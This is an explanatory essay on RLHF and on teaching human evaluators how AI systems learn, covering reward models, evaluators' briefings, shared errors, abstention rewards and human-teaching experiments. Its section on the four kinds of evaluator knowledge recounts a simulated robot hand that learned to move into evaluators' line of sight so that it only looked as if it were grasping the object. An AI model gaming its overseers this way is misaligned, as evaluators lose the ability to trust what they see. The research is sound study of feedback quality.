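# Teaching human evaluators how an AI works so that their feedback is useful

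## What human evaluators do and what they can be taught

Human feedback is one of the main ways developers shape AI systems. They ask people to judge samples of what a system does, then use the judgements to change the system or measure how good it is. Companies call these people annotators, raters, labellers or AI trainers. Here, "evaluator" covers all of them, and "feedback" means any of their judgements that a learning system or its developers use.

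Evaluators normally learn what counts as a good answer before they start. It is much less settled whether they should also learn how the system changes in response to their ratings, how it arrived at the answer they are rating, or what it could see and do at the time. Experimental results are more mixed than one might expect, since intuitively such knowledge should help, just as a driving instructor gives better corrections when they know what the pupil can see in the mirrors. Sorting out these results requires some vocabulary.

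### Who gives feedback, and in what form

Many evaluators earn all or part of their living from this work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) put the number of contractors working on the company's models in the thousands and reported that several had been fired for using AI to do their work.

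Other evaluators already have a profession. Mercor, which sells training data, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to a feature by Josh Dzieza of The Verge, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Such experts often write the scoring guide (a "rubric") that developers use to teach models and grade their answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this work to designing a bar exam.

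Ordinary users also give feedback, sometimes without thinking of it as work. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presume that these choices are used to train a later model. People who teach robots and game-playing programs are evaluators too, and may judge each movement as it happens.

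*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ten kinds of judgement that evaluators can make. An evaluator can give a reply a score out of five (a rating) or pick the better of two (a comparison). Someone watching a robot can approve or disapprove of a single action, advise the next one, or correct the last one by supplying what the robot should have done. An evaluator can also write a critique describing what is wrong. A critique may convey much more than the one bit of information in a comparison, because it can include the reason for the judgement.

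### One comparison, from the click to the changed chatbot

Chatbots usually learn from human evaluators through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is whatever decides what the system does next, which here is the chatbot itself.

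A user has asked which planet has the most moons. The evaluator chooses reply A, which is just the word "Saturn", over reply B, a friendly paragraph that wrongly names Jupiter.

The evaluator's click creates a record of the prompt, the two replies and which reply was preferred. If several evaluators judged the same pair, the developers first combine their votes, for instance by majority. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts this as a separate step because there is more than one defensible way to do it.

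Next comes the reward model, a second neural network whose only job is to take a prompt and a reply and put out a score. Developers adjust its internal parameters, written $\phi$, until its scores fit the whole pile of records as well as possible. In the notation of Casper and colleagues, they minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\hat{r}_\phi(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r(\phi)$$

Here $x_i$ is a pair of replies, $y_i$ is the evaluator's choice, and $\hat{r}_\phi$ is the reward model. The loss $\ell$ grows when the scores don't match the choice, and $\lambda_r$ is a regulariser, a term that typically discourages overfitting. Predicting a choice from the scores requires an assumption about how people choose, called a preference model. If the Jupiter paragraph started with the higher score, this step lowers its score and raises the score of "Saturn".

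The chatbot changes only at this stage. It produces replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for departing too far from the original chatbot, since otherwise it may produce strange text that happens to score well. They can repeat the process with new comparisons. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

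An evaluator's click changes replies that the evaluator will never see, through a pattern that a network has learned from thousands of clicks. The record does not include the reason for the click. The reply "Saturn" was correct, but also short and a bit curt. If short replies win often enough in the data, the reward model can learn to score short replies higher, even if the evaluators chose them for other reasons.

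### Four things an evaluator may know

The *rating criteria* describe which qualities make an AI's output good, such as accuracy or politeness, and which matter more when they conflict. Developers routinely teach these criteria to evaluators.

The *learning rule* is the procedure by which a system turns feedback into changed behaviour. The reward model above is part of one such rule, but under other rules the same button press has a different meaning. Kaufmann and colleagues mention two early systems for teaching by live approval. TAMER treats a person's signal as an estimate of how good an action is in the long run, while COACH treats it as an estimate of how much better the action is than the program's current behaviour. If a teacher praises the program less as it learns a task, as people tend to do with children, the feedback suits COACH quite well, but TAMER treats the fading praise as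 evidence that the action has become worse.

Evaluators can also be taught *how the system produces its outputs*. A language model first learns to predict which words are likely to follow a prompt. An evaluator who knows this has reason to doubt that the model looked up the source in a confidently worded footnote.

The *environment* is the setting in which the AI acts, including its tools, what it can observe and what its actions cause. Casper and colleagues retell an experiment in which evaluators watched two-dimensional pictures of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The evaluators had sound criteria but could not see depth, so the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same on the screen as reaching it.

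The four overlap somewhat. Coyne compares ways of wording the question put to evaluators, one of which asks whether the system should be unable to produce a given output. That question is about criteria, but it also reveals what the answer will be used for. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" reveals much less about that use and encourages evaluators to guess what the designers would say.

### Telling, practising, and supplying a tool

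Developers can give evaluators such knowledge through a briefing, training or an assistance tool. In the robot hand example, a briefing would tell evaluators before they start judging that the picture is flat, so a hand in front of the object may not be touching it. In training, evaluators would judge a few clips, find out after each whether the hand really had hold of the object, and perhaps get better at spotting the cases that fooled them. An assistance tool would give them more information while they judge, such as a second camera angle.

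Of the three, only the tool is certain to add the missing view. Telling evaluators that they cannot see depth may make them more cautious, but it does not let them see it. Training helps only if shadows or some other cue in the flat picture reveal the contact. For other gaps, briefing could well help more than the tool. One sentence of briefing might teach evaluators that a learning rule treats silence as disapproval, which no camera angle will reveal. Studies that combine two of these methods, such as a lecture followed by practice with answers, cannot show which one caused any improvement.

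### Mental models

Teaching evaluators, by any method, is meant to improve their *mental model*, the internal picture of how a system works that they use to predict it and act on it. A functional mental model covers only how to use the system, while a structural one covers how and why it works.

Many people, for example, have a functional model of their home thermostat. They know that if they set the dial to 20, the room ends up comfortable, and on most days that is all they need. But when they come home to a freezing house, they turn the dial to 30 to warm it faster. An ordinary thermostat only switches the boiler on below the chosen temperature and off above it, so the higher setting makes no difference for the first hour and later makes the room far too hot. Someone with the structural model leaves the dial at 20 because they know a higher setting won't heat the room faster.

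An evaluator's functional model might be "click the better reply and the chatbot improves". A structural model would include the reward model and the fact that it receives the evaluator's choices but not the reasons for them. Whether the structural model leads to better clicks has to be tested, as researchers have done with users of a music recommender. The thermostat example gives some support to both sides, because the functional model did fail, but only when its owner tried something clever.

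### What evaluators are told at present

Instructions on the criteria can be detailed. Under NVIDIA's published guidelines for its dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), evaluators score each of two replies from one to five on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They justify the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, then rank the two replies and explain the ranking. They may check facts with a search engine. At OpenAI, according to the guides that Cox saw, contractors first summarise what they believe the user wants, then rate and critique the replies. The documents also show them steering ChatGPT away from flattery and from describing itself as if it were human.

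NVIDIA's guidelines also include some information about the environment, in a rule about which tasks to skip. Evaluators learn that the models may be unable to open web pages, read files on the computer, know today's date or handle images, and that the assistant cannot refer back to earlier conversations with the same user. Without this information, an evaluator could easily mark a reply down for not summarising a link the model could not open.

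Evaluators are told different amounts about what their ratings are for. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* evaluators consented, through the vendors who employed them, to the use of their data in model training. Katya, a writer in Dzieza's feature, spent her first Mercor project writing model answers and lists of criteria for a chatbot. She knew that she was training an AI, but nobody told her whose it was or what the project was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". This seems to be common. Tech Policy Press describes listings for data work that very often leave out the final client and give the project a nickname, and Mercor's contractors work under heavy non-disclosure agreements. Whether evaluators know that their judgements train a model, whose model it is, and how the training uses those judgements are separate questions, and the press reports mostly cover the first two.

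The best data on how evaluators are prepared come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and TechEquity based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Fifteen percent called their training highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective. According to the report's summary, 87% "regularly" received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, but that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never", even those who said it happened about once a month. Forty-six percent said it happened every week or every day. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably drew in people with grievances, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The individual accounts are still informative. One worker had to reach 97% accuracy with documents that did not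 cover the range of replies to be rated. Another did not know what the metrics were for and got no clear answer about what the company was collecting.

Poor instructions add noise, and Lodoen and Orchard point out that they can also introduce systematic bias, an error that many evaluators share, so averaging over more evaluators does not remove it. Casper and colleagues found in 2023 that nobody had published research on how the framing of instructions affects RLHF. Outsiders are badly placed to do this research. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, but Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that people outside the company do not know exactly how it turns that document into instructions for evaluators.

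### When the thing to judge is a long run of actions

Most of this practice developed around single chat replies, which an evaluator can read in full. AI systems increasingly work as agents that click, type and run commands on a computer for hundreds of steps, and the evaluator has to judge the whole sequence. One item in *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of automated judges, has 195 steps, and a judge has to work out which of them are relevant to whether the task succeeded. Checking only the finished file is quicker, but an agent can produce the right file in a way nobody would approve of.

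In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) asked annotators to label which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it finished the job. A single task took between 5 and 20 hours. The annotators had at least six months' experience with this kind of work. Before starting, they also had to complete training on Linux (the operating system the agents were using), pass a test on it, and complete two sample tasks that the organisers checked against reference answers. After an annotator labelled a task, a reviewer labelled it independently, and the software highlighted their disagreements.

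Other studies use an assistance tool to reduce the labour. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents with 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps, used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then read each complete run and made the final decision. This takes far less work than labelling from scratch, but both people start from the same draft and may miss the same things.

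The OSWorld-Pro annotators agreed closely with their reviewers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.987 for which subgoal a step was aiming at. There was no untrained group for comparison, so this agreement can't be credited to the Linux training, and two people can agree and both be wrong. Agreement was lowest, at 0.847, on whether a subgoal was feasible. Wang and colleagues suspect that this label is partly subjective. In their example, a menu option is hidden in a submenu that nobody has opened yet, so the subgoal looks impossible until someone finds it. An evaluator who knows the program well would know where to look.

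## The argument that evaluators must first understand the AI

The annotators on OSWorld-Pro had to pass a Linux test before they could judge an agent using a Linux computer. It is tempting to generalise from this and say that nobody's feedback is worth much until they understand the AI they are judging, including how it learns from them. The argument for that view needs five premises:

1. The learning rule decides what a piece of feedback does to the system, whatever the evaluator meant by it.
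2. Evaluators who have had no teaching hold false beliefs about the learning rule, the system or the environment.
3. These beliefs distort their feedback in ways that averaging over many evaluators does not remove.
4. Teaching corrects both the beliefs and the feedback.
5. Teaching does not add new errors of the same size.

The argument fails if any one of these is false, but it may hold for some kinds of feedback and not others.

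### What would count for or against each premise

Premise 1 is close to true by construction, since the learning system usually receives an evaluator's click without the reason for it. Researchers could test it by feeding the same clicks to two learning rules and checking whether the resulting systems behave differently. The premise would be false for a learner that could work out what people meant, perhaps by asking them. But it doesn't establish how often a click's effect differs from what the evaluator meant. Someone who clicks on the more accurate reply because they want accurate replies may get them without knowing what a reward model is.

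To test premise 2, researchers can ask untaught evaluators to predict how the system will change after some feedback, then compare the predictions with what happens. Accurate predictions would count against the premise. So would ignorance, which is easy to confuse with a false belief. An evaluator with a wrong theory of the learning rule may adjust their choices to suit it, like the person who turns the thermostat up to 30 to heat the room faster, while an evaluator with no theory may simply pick the better reply, which is what the reward model needs.

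If premise 3 is true, evaluators' errors should be concentrated on the same items and lean in the same direction. The premise fails if the errors are scattered, or if the false beliefs don't change anyone's ratings. For example, an evaluator may wrongly believe that an engineer reads every rating and still give the same ratings they would have given otherwise.

Premise 4 is that evaluators can learn how the system works and that learning this changes their feedback. A quiz tests only the first claim, because people can answer every question correctly and go on rating as before. A good test would randomly assign evaluators to teaching or no teaching and measure both their beliefs and their feedback.

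Premise 5 is probably the hardest to test, because researchers have to look for errors they did not anticipate. If everyone gets the same briefing, they are likely to share any mistake it causes.

### Random errors and shared errors

Casper and colleagues model a piece of feedback as $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the human, $x_i$ is what the human sees and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. A misclick is part of $\epsilon_i$ and averages out, but a false belief that most evaluators hold is part of $f$ and does not.

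Suppose evaluators vote on which of two replies is correct. In one population, each person errs 30% of the time, independently of everyone else. In the other, 60% of people share a false belief that makes them choose the wrong reply, and everybody else chooses correctly. The chance that the majority is wrong depends on how many people vote:

| Evaluators voting | Independent errors, 30% each | False belief shared by 60% |
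|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | 0.0013% | 98% |

With 101 evaluators, the majority in the first population gets about one question in 77,000 wrong. In the second, adding evaluators makes the majority less reliable, and with a thousand it is practically certain to be wrong. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as it grows if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong.

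These situations can have the same average error rate. If the false belief affects half of the questions and nobody errs on the rest, the second population also makes errors 30% of the time, but its majority answer is wrong on half of the questions.

A majority vote can still be right when some evaluators share a false belief. If 40% of people hold the belief, a majority vote among 101 evaluators is right about 98% of the time. Premise 3 therefore requires the belief to be common as well as false, at least where developers take a majority vote. Where only one evaluator judges each pair of replies, the mistaken judgments of the 40% go into the training data with everyone else's. The reward model is then trained to score the two replies as closer in quality than they are.

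Evaluators may plausibly share some errors of this kind. Casper and colleagues mention that evaluators who have to choose text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive replies with little content. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. Neither example shows that a false belief about the AI causes the preference. People may just like confident answers, in which case teaching them about reward models might not change much.

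### Necessary, or only helpful

If calling understanding a "prerequisite" means that feedback is useless without it, then a single group of untaught evaluators whose feedback trained a good system would refute the claim. The claim is hard to believe for all feedback, because many people have helped train chatbots without knowing whose chatbot they were training. It could still be true for particular tasks, such as judging whether a hidden menu option exists.

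A weaker claim is that understanding the AI helps evaluators give useful feedback. Testing this claim requires comparing taught and untaught evaluators. The size of the benefit also matters, because developers could spend the same time and money on something else.

Developers could adapt the learner to people as they are. Instead of asking every teacher not to let their praise fade, they can switch from TAMER to COACH. They can also model evaluators' false beliefs about the environment and correct for them. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion that evaluators must learn something also requires that no change to the learner would work as well. Somebody has to understand both the learning rule and how people give feedback, but it may be enough if the developers do.

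### Four measures of useful feedback

Whether teaching "improves" feedback depends on what one measures. Four measures are in common use, and they can disagree.

*Accuracy against a known answer* is the share of judgements that match a trusted reference, such as a sensor reading that shows whether a robot hand really held the object. It is the most direct measure, but it works only when the answer is already known.

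*Agreement among evaluators* is popular because it needs no answer key, but it gives little information about whether the evaluators are right. In the population with independent errors above, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. In the population with the shared false belief, they agree 52% of the time on the affected questions. These rates are similar, even though the majority is almost always right in the first case and almost always wrong in the second. If the false belief spreads to 90% of people, agreement on those questions rises to 82%.

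*Fit to the assumed preference model* is how well people's choices follow the pattern that the algorithm assumes. An evaluator who always picks the longer reply would fit very well, because a reward model could predict every choice from length alone, but might be no more accurate than chance.

*Performance of the trained system* is what developers ultimately care about, but measuring it takes a training run and a good test of the result. It can also diverge from accuracy. For example, under COACH, a teacher who praises a clumsy attempt for improving on the last one may teach the program well, even if a neutral judge would mark it low.

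### When developers may reshape a judgement

Teaching people changes how they judge, and sometimes that defeats the purpose of asking them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, and the role determines how far teaching can legitimately change an annotator's judgments.

Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreement with their own judgements, with a soft cut-off at 75%. If an annotator's job is to judge as the designers would, the designers can correct the annotator simply because they disagree.

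Under *evidence*, annotators give the designers information they lack. If that information is a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, teaching annotators is fine as long as it makes them more reliable. But if the designers want to learn what a community finds offensive, teaching annotators what to find offensive would spoil the measurement, much as coaching respondents would spoil a poll.

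In the *authority* view, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Their authority depends on their independence, which designers would undermine by choosing annotators who agree with them, calibrating annotators with worked examples or overruling annotators who deviate.

This probably doesn't rule out telling such a group how the AI learns. Legislators are no less independent for knowing what a bill will do. Worked examples are riskier because they include the designers' verdicts. The two are hard to separate in practice, since any example of training "going wrong" depends on someone's view of what counts as wrong.

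How to interpret agreement between annotators also depends on their role. Low agreement suggests noise if they are supposed to extend the designers' judgement or report a fact. But some disagreement is expected if they are supposed to represent a divided public, and a course that removes it may remove the information the developers wanted. Coyne advises splitting up the work, using extension for style, evidence for medication doses and authority for political controversies.

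Actual projects often mix the roles. In 2022, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but it ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks the channel diluted the workers' own judgement with the designers', though it may have been unavoidable.

### A hard case: rewarding "I don't know"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to name the spin-off film about Han Solo, and it replies "I don't know." The reply deserves a reward if the model doesn't know the title, but if it could have produced the title, the reward trains it to withhold answers it could give. An evaluator can't tell which is the case from the reply alone.

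The film comes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* dates to April 19. According to The Decoder, Schulman was mainly concerned with people who write the example answers used to train a model. A correct answer teaches the model to state a fact it has already learned from its original training text, but if it hasn't learned that fact, the same answer teaches it to make up something that looks like an answer. The people writing the answers usually can't tell which facts the model has learned.

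Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, used this to argue for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers. Made-up answers are mostly wrong, so making things up should earn bad scores in the long run. Goldberg suggested a high score for correct answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors. One unconvinced reader pointed out that the version of InstructGPT trained only to imitate written answers made things up less than the version trained with RLHF. Another asked why training that updates the whole network wouldn't teach it the new fact.

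#### Testing the claim about correct answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, under varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they trained it on correct answers, half of them to questions it didn't know. At the best stopping point, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, its accuracy on new questions was 43.0%. Learning the rest lowered its accuracy to 38.8%, even though every training answer was correct.

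They also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43%, and about 22% wrongly, down from 57%. Whether the relabelling helped depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Schulman's explanation for the damage has held up less well. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) began by reproducing the effect in small open models. As a model learned new facts, its accuracy on facts it had known well fell by about 15 percentage points. They then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the harm came from teaching the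 model to answer beyond its knowledge, both kinds of name should do similar damage. With a million facts, accuracy fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by between 0 and 4 points when they were codes.

New facts thus seem to cause harm mainly by interfering with similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts the model had already learned, so their result does not settle whether correct answers also train a model to make up answers about facts it never learned. They cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. Annotators wouldn't need to know anything about this penalty to write the answers.

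#### Scoring without seeing what the model knows

A related problem is that the way evaluators grade answers can reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, "I don't know" is never the best reply, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining.

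Their fix is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer costs nine points. The grader only has to know whether the answer is right. The comparison with the model's own confidence is left to the model.

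In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a fixed version of such a reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. On a test where a small Llama model could use retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

The effect of the zero in this scheme varies, because the learning rule compares each reply's score with the average for several replies that the model gave to the same question. If the model gave one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average is −0.5 and the zero encourages "I don't know", but if it gave one right answer and one "I don't know", the average is +0.5 and the zero discourages it. The grader has no information about what the model knows, but the other replies provide a rough estimate of it for the learning rule to use. This is an example of premise 1, and here it helps the evaluator.

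The estimate can go badly wrong. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that, early in training, wrong answers and "I don't know" often appeared together with no right answer among them, which pushed models towards abstaining on nearly everything. One model trained this way abstained on 83% of questions and got 11.9% right. In their alternative, KARL, software checks whether any of the model's attempts at a question was correct. If one was, "I don't know" earns −1, and if none was, it earns +1. They compared the rewards on a set of real search questions, again with a small Llama model:

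| Reward used in training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| +1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| +1 right, 0 "I don't know", −1 wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Which reward is best depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the simple right-or-not reward is best. KARL is best when the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, and the fixed three-way reward is best when the penalty is twice that. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the three-way reward implicitly sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers.

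In Coyne's terms, "should we reward this?" covers both whether an answer is correct and how sure a chatbot should be before it gives one. Correctness is a matter of evidence, but the required confidence is partly a value judgement, which nobody can settle by learning more about the model. Developers who teach evaluators a confidence threshold are asking them to apply the developers' own choice.

These results count against the strict claim that evaluators must know what the model knows. They count less against the claim that knowing this helps, since Gao and colleagues added that information and got more right answers than with the fixed reward, but also some extra wrong ones. All of these methods rely on questions with an answer key. Evaluators who compare open-ended replies often have none, and Schulman noted that they may lack the information to check a claim at all. A briefing might make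 them less harsh on hedged replies in general, but it would not tell them whether a particular "I don't know" was warranted, because that depends on the question and the model, and changes during training.

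## Telling people how a learning program uses their feedback

A chatbot's knowledge changes during training, but the rule by which it learns usually stays the same, so evaluators could learn the rule once and use it for every judgement. Robotics researchers have tested whether knowing such a rule helps. Their experiments date from 2019 or earlier and use learning programs simple enough that one can work out exactly what a piece of feedback does, which is much harder with a chatbot.

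### How people teach when nobody tells them how

In the video game Sophie's Kitchen, a character called Sophie has to learn to bake a cake. The player can teach her only by dragging the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, at any strength from −1 to +1, and can click on an object to show that a message is about it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 17 of the 18 people who played the game taught Sophie the task.

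On average, 69.8% of a player's messages were positive. Most players gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still making mostly mistakes, and several said they thought Sophie would learn better that way. Players also used the messages to give directions, although the instructions described them as feedback. 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. No step towards a cake had happened yet, so these players can only have meant something like "use this next".

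Sophie has no way to pick up that meaning. The program behind the character uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, estimating how much reward will follow. After an action that earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, it updates the number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

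Here $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment (0.3 in this game) and $\gamma$ (0.75) discounts later rewards. Suppose all the program's values are still zero and Sophie has just put the spoon down. The player clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "now take the bowl". The program raises its value for putting the spoon down from 0 to 0.3 and leaves its value for picking up the bowl at zero.

Encouragement can also train the wrong behaviour. If a player sends +0.5 after every harmless step, an endless series of harmless steps has a discounted total of $0.5/(1-0.75) = 2$, while a single +1 for a finished cake is worth 1. A program that maximised reward would do better to keep taking harmless steps forever than to finish the cake.

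The players got their cakes anyway, partly because they changed how they taught. Many correctly concluded that clicking on objects made no difference, and stopped doing it. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to send fewer messages as the session went on, but the number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters. Players explained that they had realised their messages were helping, even when Sophie didn't visibly react. So these people started with false beliefs about the learning rule, as premise 2 says, but corrected some of them without any teaching. They weren't all novices, since on average they rated their own experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7. The corrections also came rather late, because Q-learning benefits more from rewards early in training.

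Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the program so that Sophie could accept guidance about what to do next. Their second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), reported significant improvements on several measures. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising their later journal article, reports that Sophie needed 39% fewer actions. In further versions of the game, players could reward Sophie directly instead of the kitchen in general, which evened out praise and criticism, and Sophie could undo a bad action, which made learning faster. Players could keep encouraging and directing Sophie because the program now had ways to receive those messages.

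### A recipe for teaching "angry face"

The opposite approach is to leave the program unchanged and tell people what it needs. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, did this with a simulated robot that had to learn to recognise cartoon faces. Each face has 16 features, each with two possible values. An "angry face" has brows with raised outer ends and a mouth that turns down, and the other 14 features don't matter.

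The robot starts with every rule that is a list of required feature values. Each of the 16 features may be required in one value, required in the other, or irrelevant, so there are $3^{16}$ possible rules, about 43 million. After each example, the robot discards the rules that don't fit. When someone tests it on a face, it answers only if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise says "Not sure".

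For this kind of rule, mathematicians know the shortest possible lesson. With $n$ features, of which $r$ matter, it takes $\min(n+1, r+2)$ examples, which is four for "angry face":

| Example | Label | Rules left | Faces the robot can classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any angry face | Angry | 65,536 | Only that one |
| The same brows and mouth, with the other 14 features reversed | Angry | 4 | 25% |
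| As above, but with the brows reversed | Not angry | 2 | 75% |
| Brows restored, mouth reversed | Not angry | 1 | 100% |

The second example rules out 14 features as requirements, because both faces are angry even though they differ in all 14. Only the brows and the mouth could still matter, and the last two examples show that both do.

People rarely teach like this. A common habit was to change one feature at a time, which takes 14 examples to rule out what the second example above rules out at once. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people were teaching the robot as they would teach a person, who might lose track if everything changed together. Changing one feature at a time may well be a good way to teach a person.

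#### What the recipe achieved

In the first experiment, 160 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each taught one of four face concepts. Half got the steps of the optimal lesson in everyday language: show an angry face, reverse everything that doesn't matter, then reverse one thing that does, put it back, and do the same with the next. The other half got no advice but could earn a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples.

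After as many examples as a perfect teacher would need, the robots' average accuracy was 0.82 with the recipe and 0.39 without it. This score counts "not sure" as wrong, and that was the answer robots taught without the recipe still gave for the other 61% of faces. The recipe group's robots were still more accurate when people chose to stop, and the group had spent less time. With the recipe, 41 of 80 teachers narrowed the robot down to the one correct rule, compared with 17 of 80 without it.

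That is a large effect, but nearly half of the people with the recipe still failed. Only 17 of them followed it perfectly, although 57 said they had no problems, so many of them must have made mistakes without noticing. Everyone who reported difficulty following it cited the "not angry" examples, where they had to remember the original face and which features they had already reversed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that stores earlier examples. Such a tool would probably help more with this part of the task than better instructions would.

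The recipe doesn't explain the learner. It leaves out the 43 million rules and the reason it is safe to reverse 14 features at once. Cakmak and Thomaz believe such an explanation could improve people's teaching, but they expected it to be highly inefficient, because people would need a lot of time to grasp the ideas and would then have to derive a good lesson from them, which is hard even for a theoretician. They didn't test this, so although instruction improved what people gave the learner, which supports half of premise 4, their experiment doesn't support the half about correcting beliefs. The experiment also counts against the view that evaluators must understand a system to give useful feedback, at least when someone else understands it well enough to write the recipe.

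This task differs somewhat from rating chatbot replies. The teachers chose which faces to show, and the software supplied the correct labels, so nobody could mislabel a face. An evaluator who compares two replies usually doesn't choose them and has to judge which is better. The closest equivalent in chatbot training is perhaps writing prompts or example answers.

#### Rules of thumb

For many learning programs, nobody knows an optimal lesson. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore tried a looser rule of thumb, to make the positive examples as varied as possible and the negative ones near misses. In a second experiment, 40 people used it to teach faces. They did better than the earlier group that got no advice, but worse than the group that got the full recipe. Some didn't know how many faces to show, or whether to alternate between positive and negative examples.

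In a third experiment, another 40 people chose from 50 photographs to teach a program to tell polar bears from other animals. The program stored the labelled photographs and gave each new one the label of the most similar photograph it had stored. After five examples, the programs taught with the rule of thumb were significantly more accurate, but by the end both groups' programs were close to perfect. With only 50 photographs, a teacher without advice could make up the difference by showing more of them.

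Everyone in this experiment also received a short briefing, which explained that the program compares the colours in pictures and how they are distributed. The people with the rule of thumb applied it by choosing other animals in the snow, which closely resemble polar bears to a program that compares only colour. But they also chose a particular panda unusually often. That panda is an obvious near miss to anyone who thinks of pandas as bears, but its colours don't make it one for the program. So people can know what a program compares and still use their own idea of similarity. Since both groups had the briefing, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

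In a fourth experiment, 40 people used a mouse to draw the Greek letter alpha and things that weren't alpha. The rule of thumb raised the final accuracy, even though people had to invent their own near misses.

#### Advice taken from experts

The recipe for faces comes from the mathematics of the learner, while *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning* bases its advice on what experienced users do. Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos watched six such users build a classifier for news articles and turned their habits into pop-up tips, such as finding ten articles on the topic first and then ten that are off it. Then 24 novices each spent 45 minutes teaching a program to recognise travel articles, some with the tips and some without.

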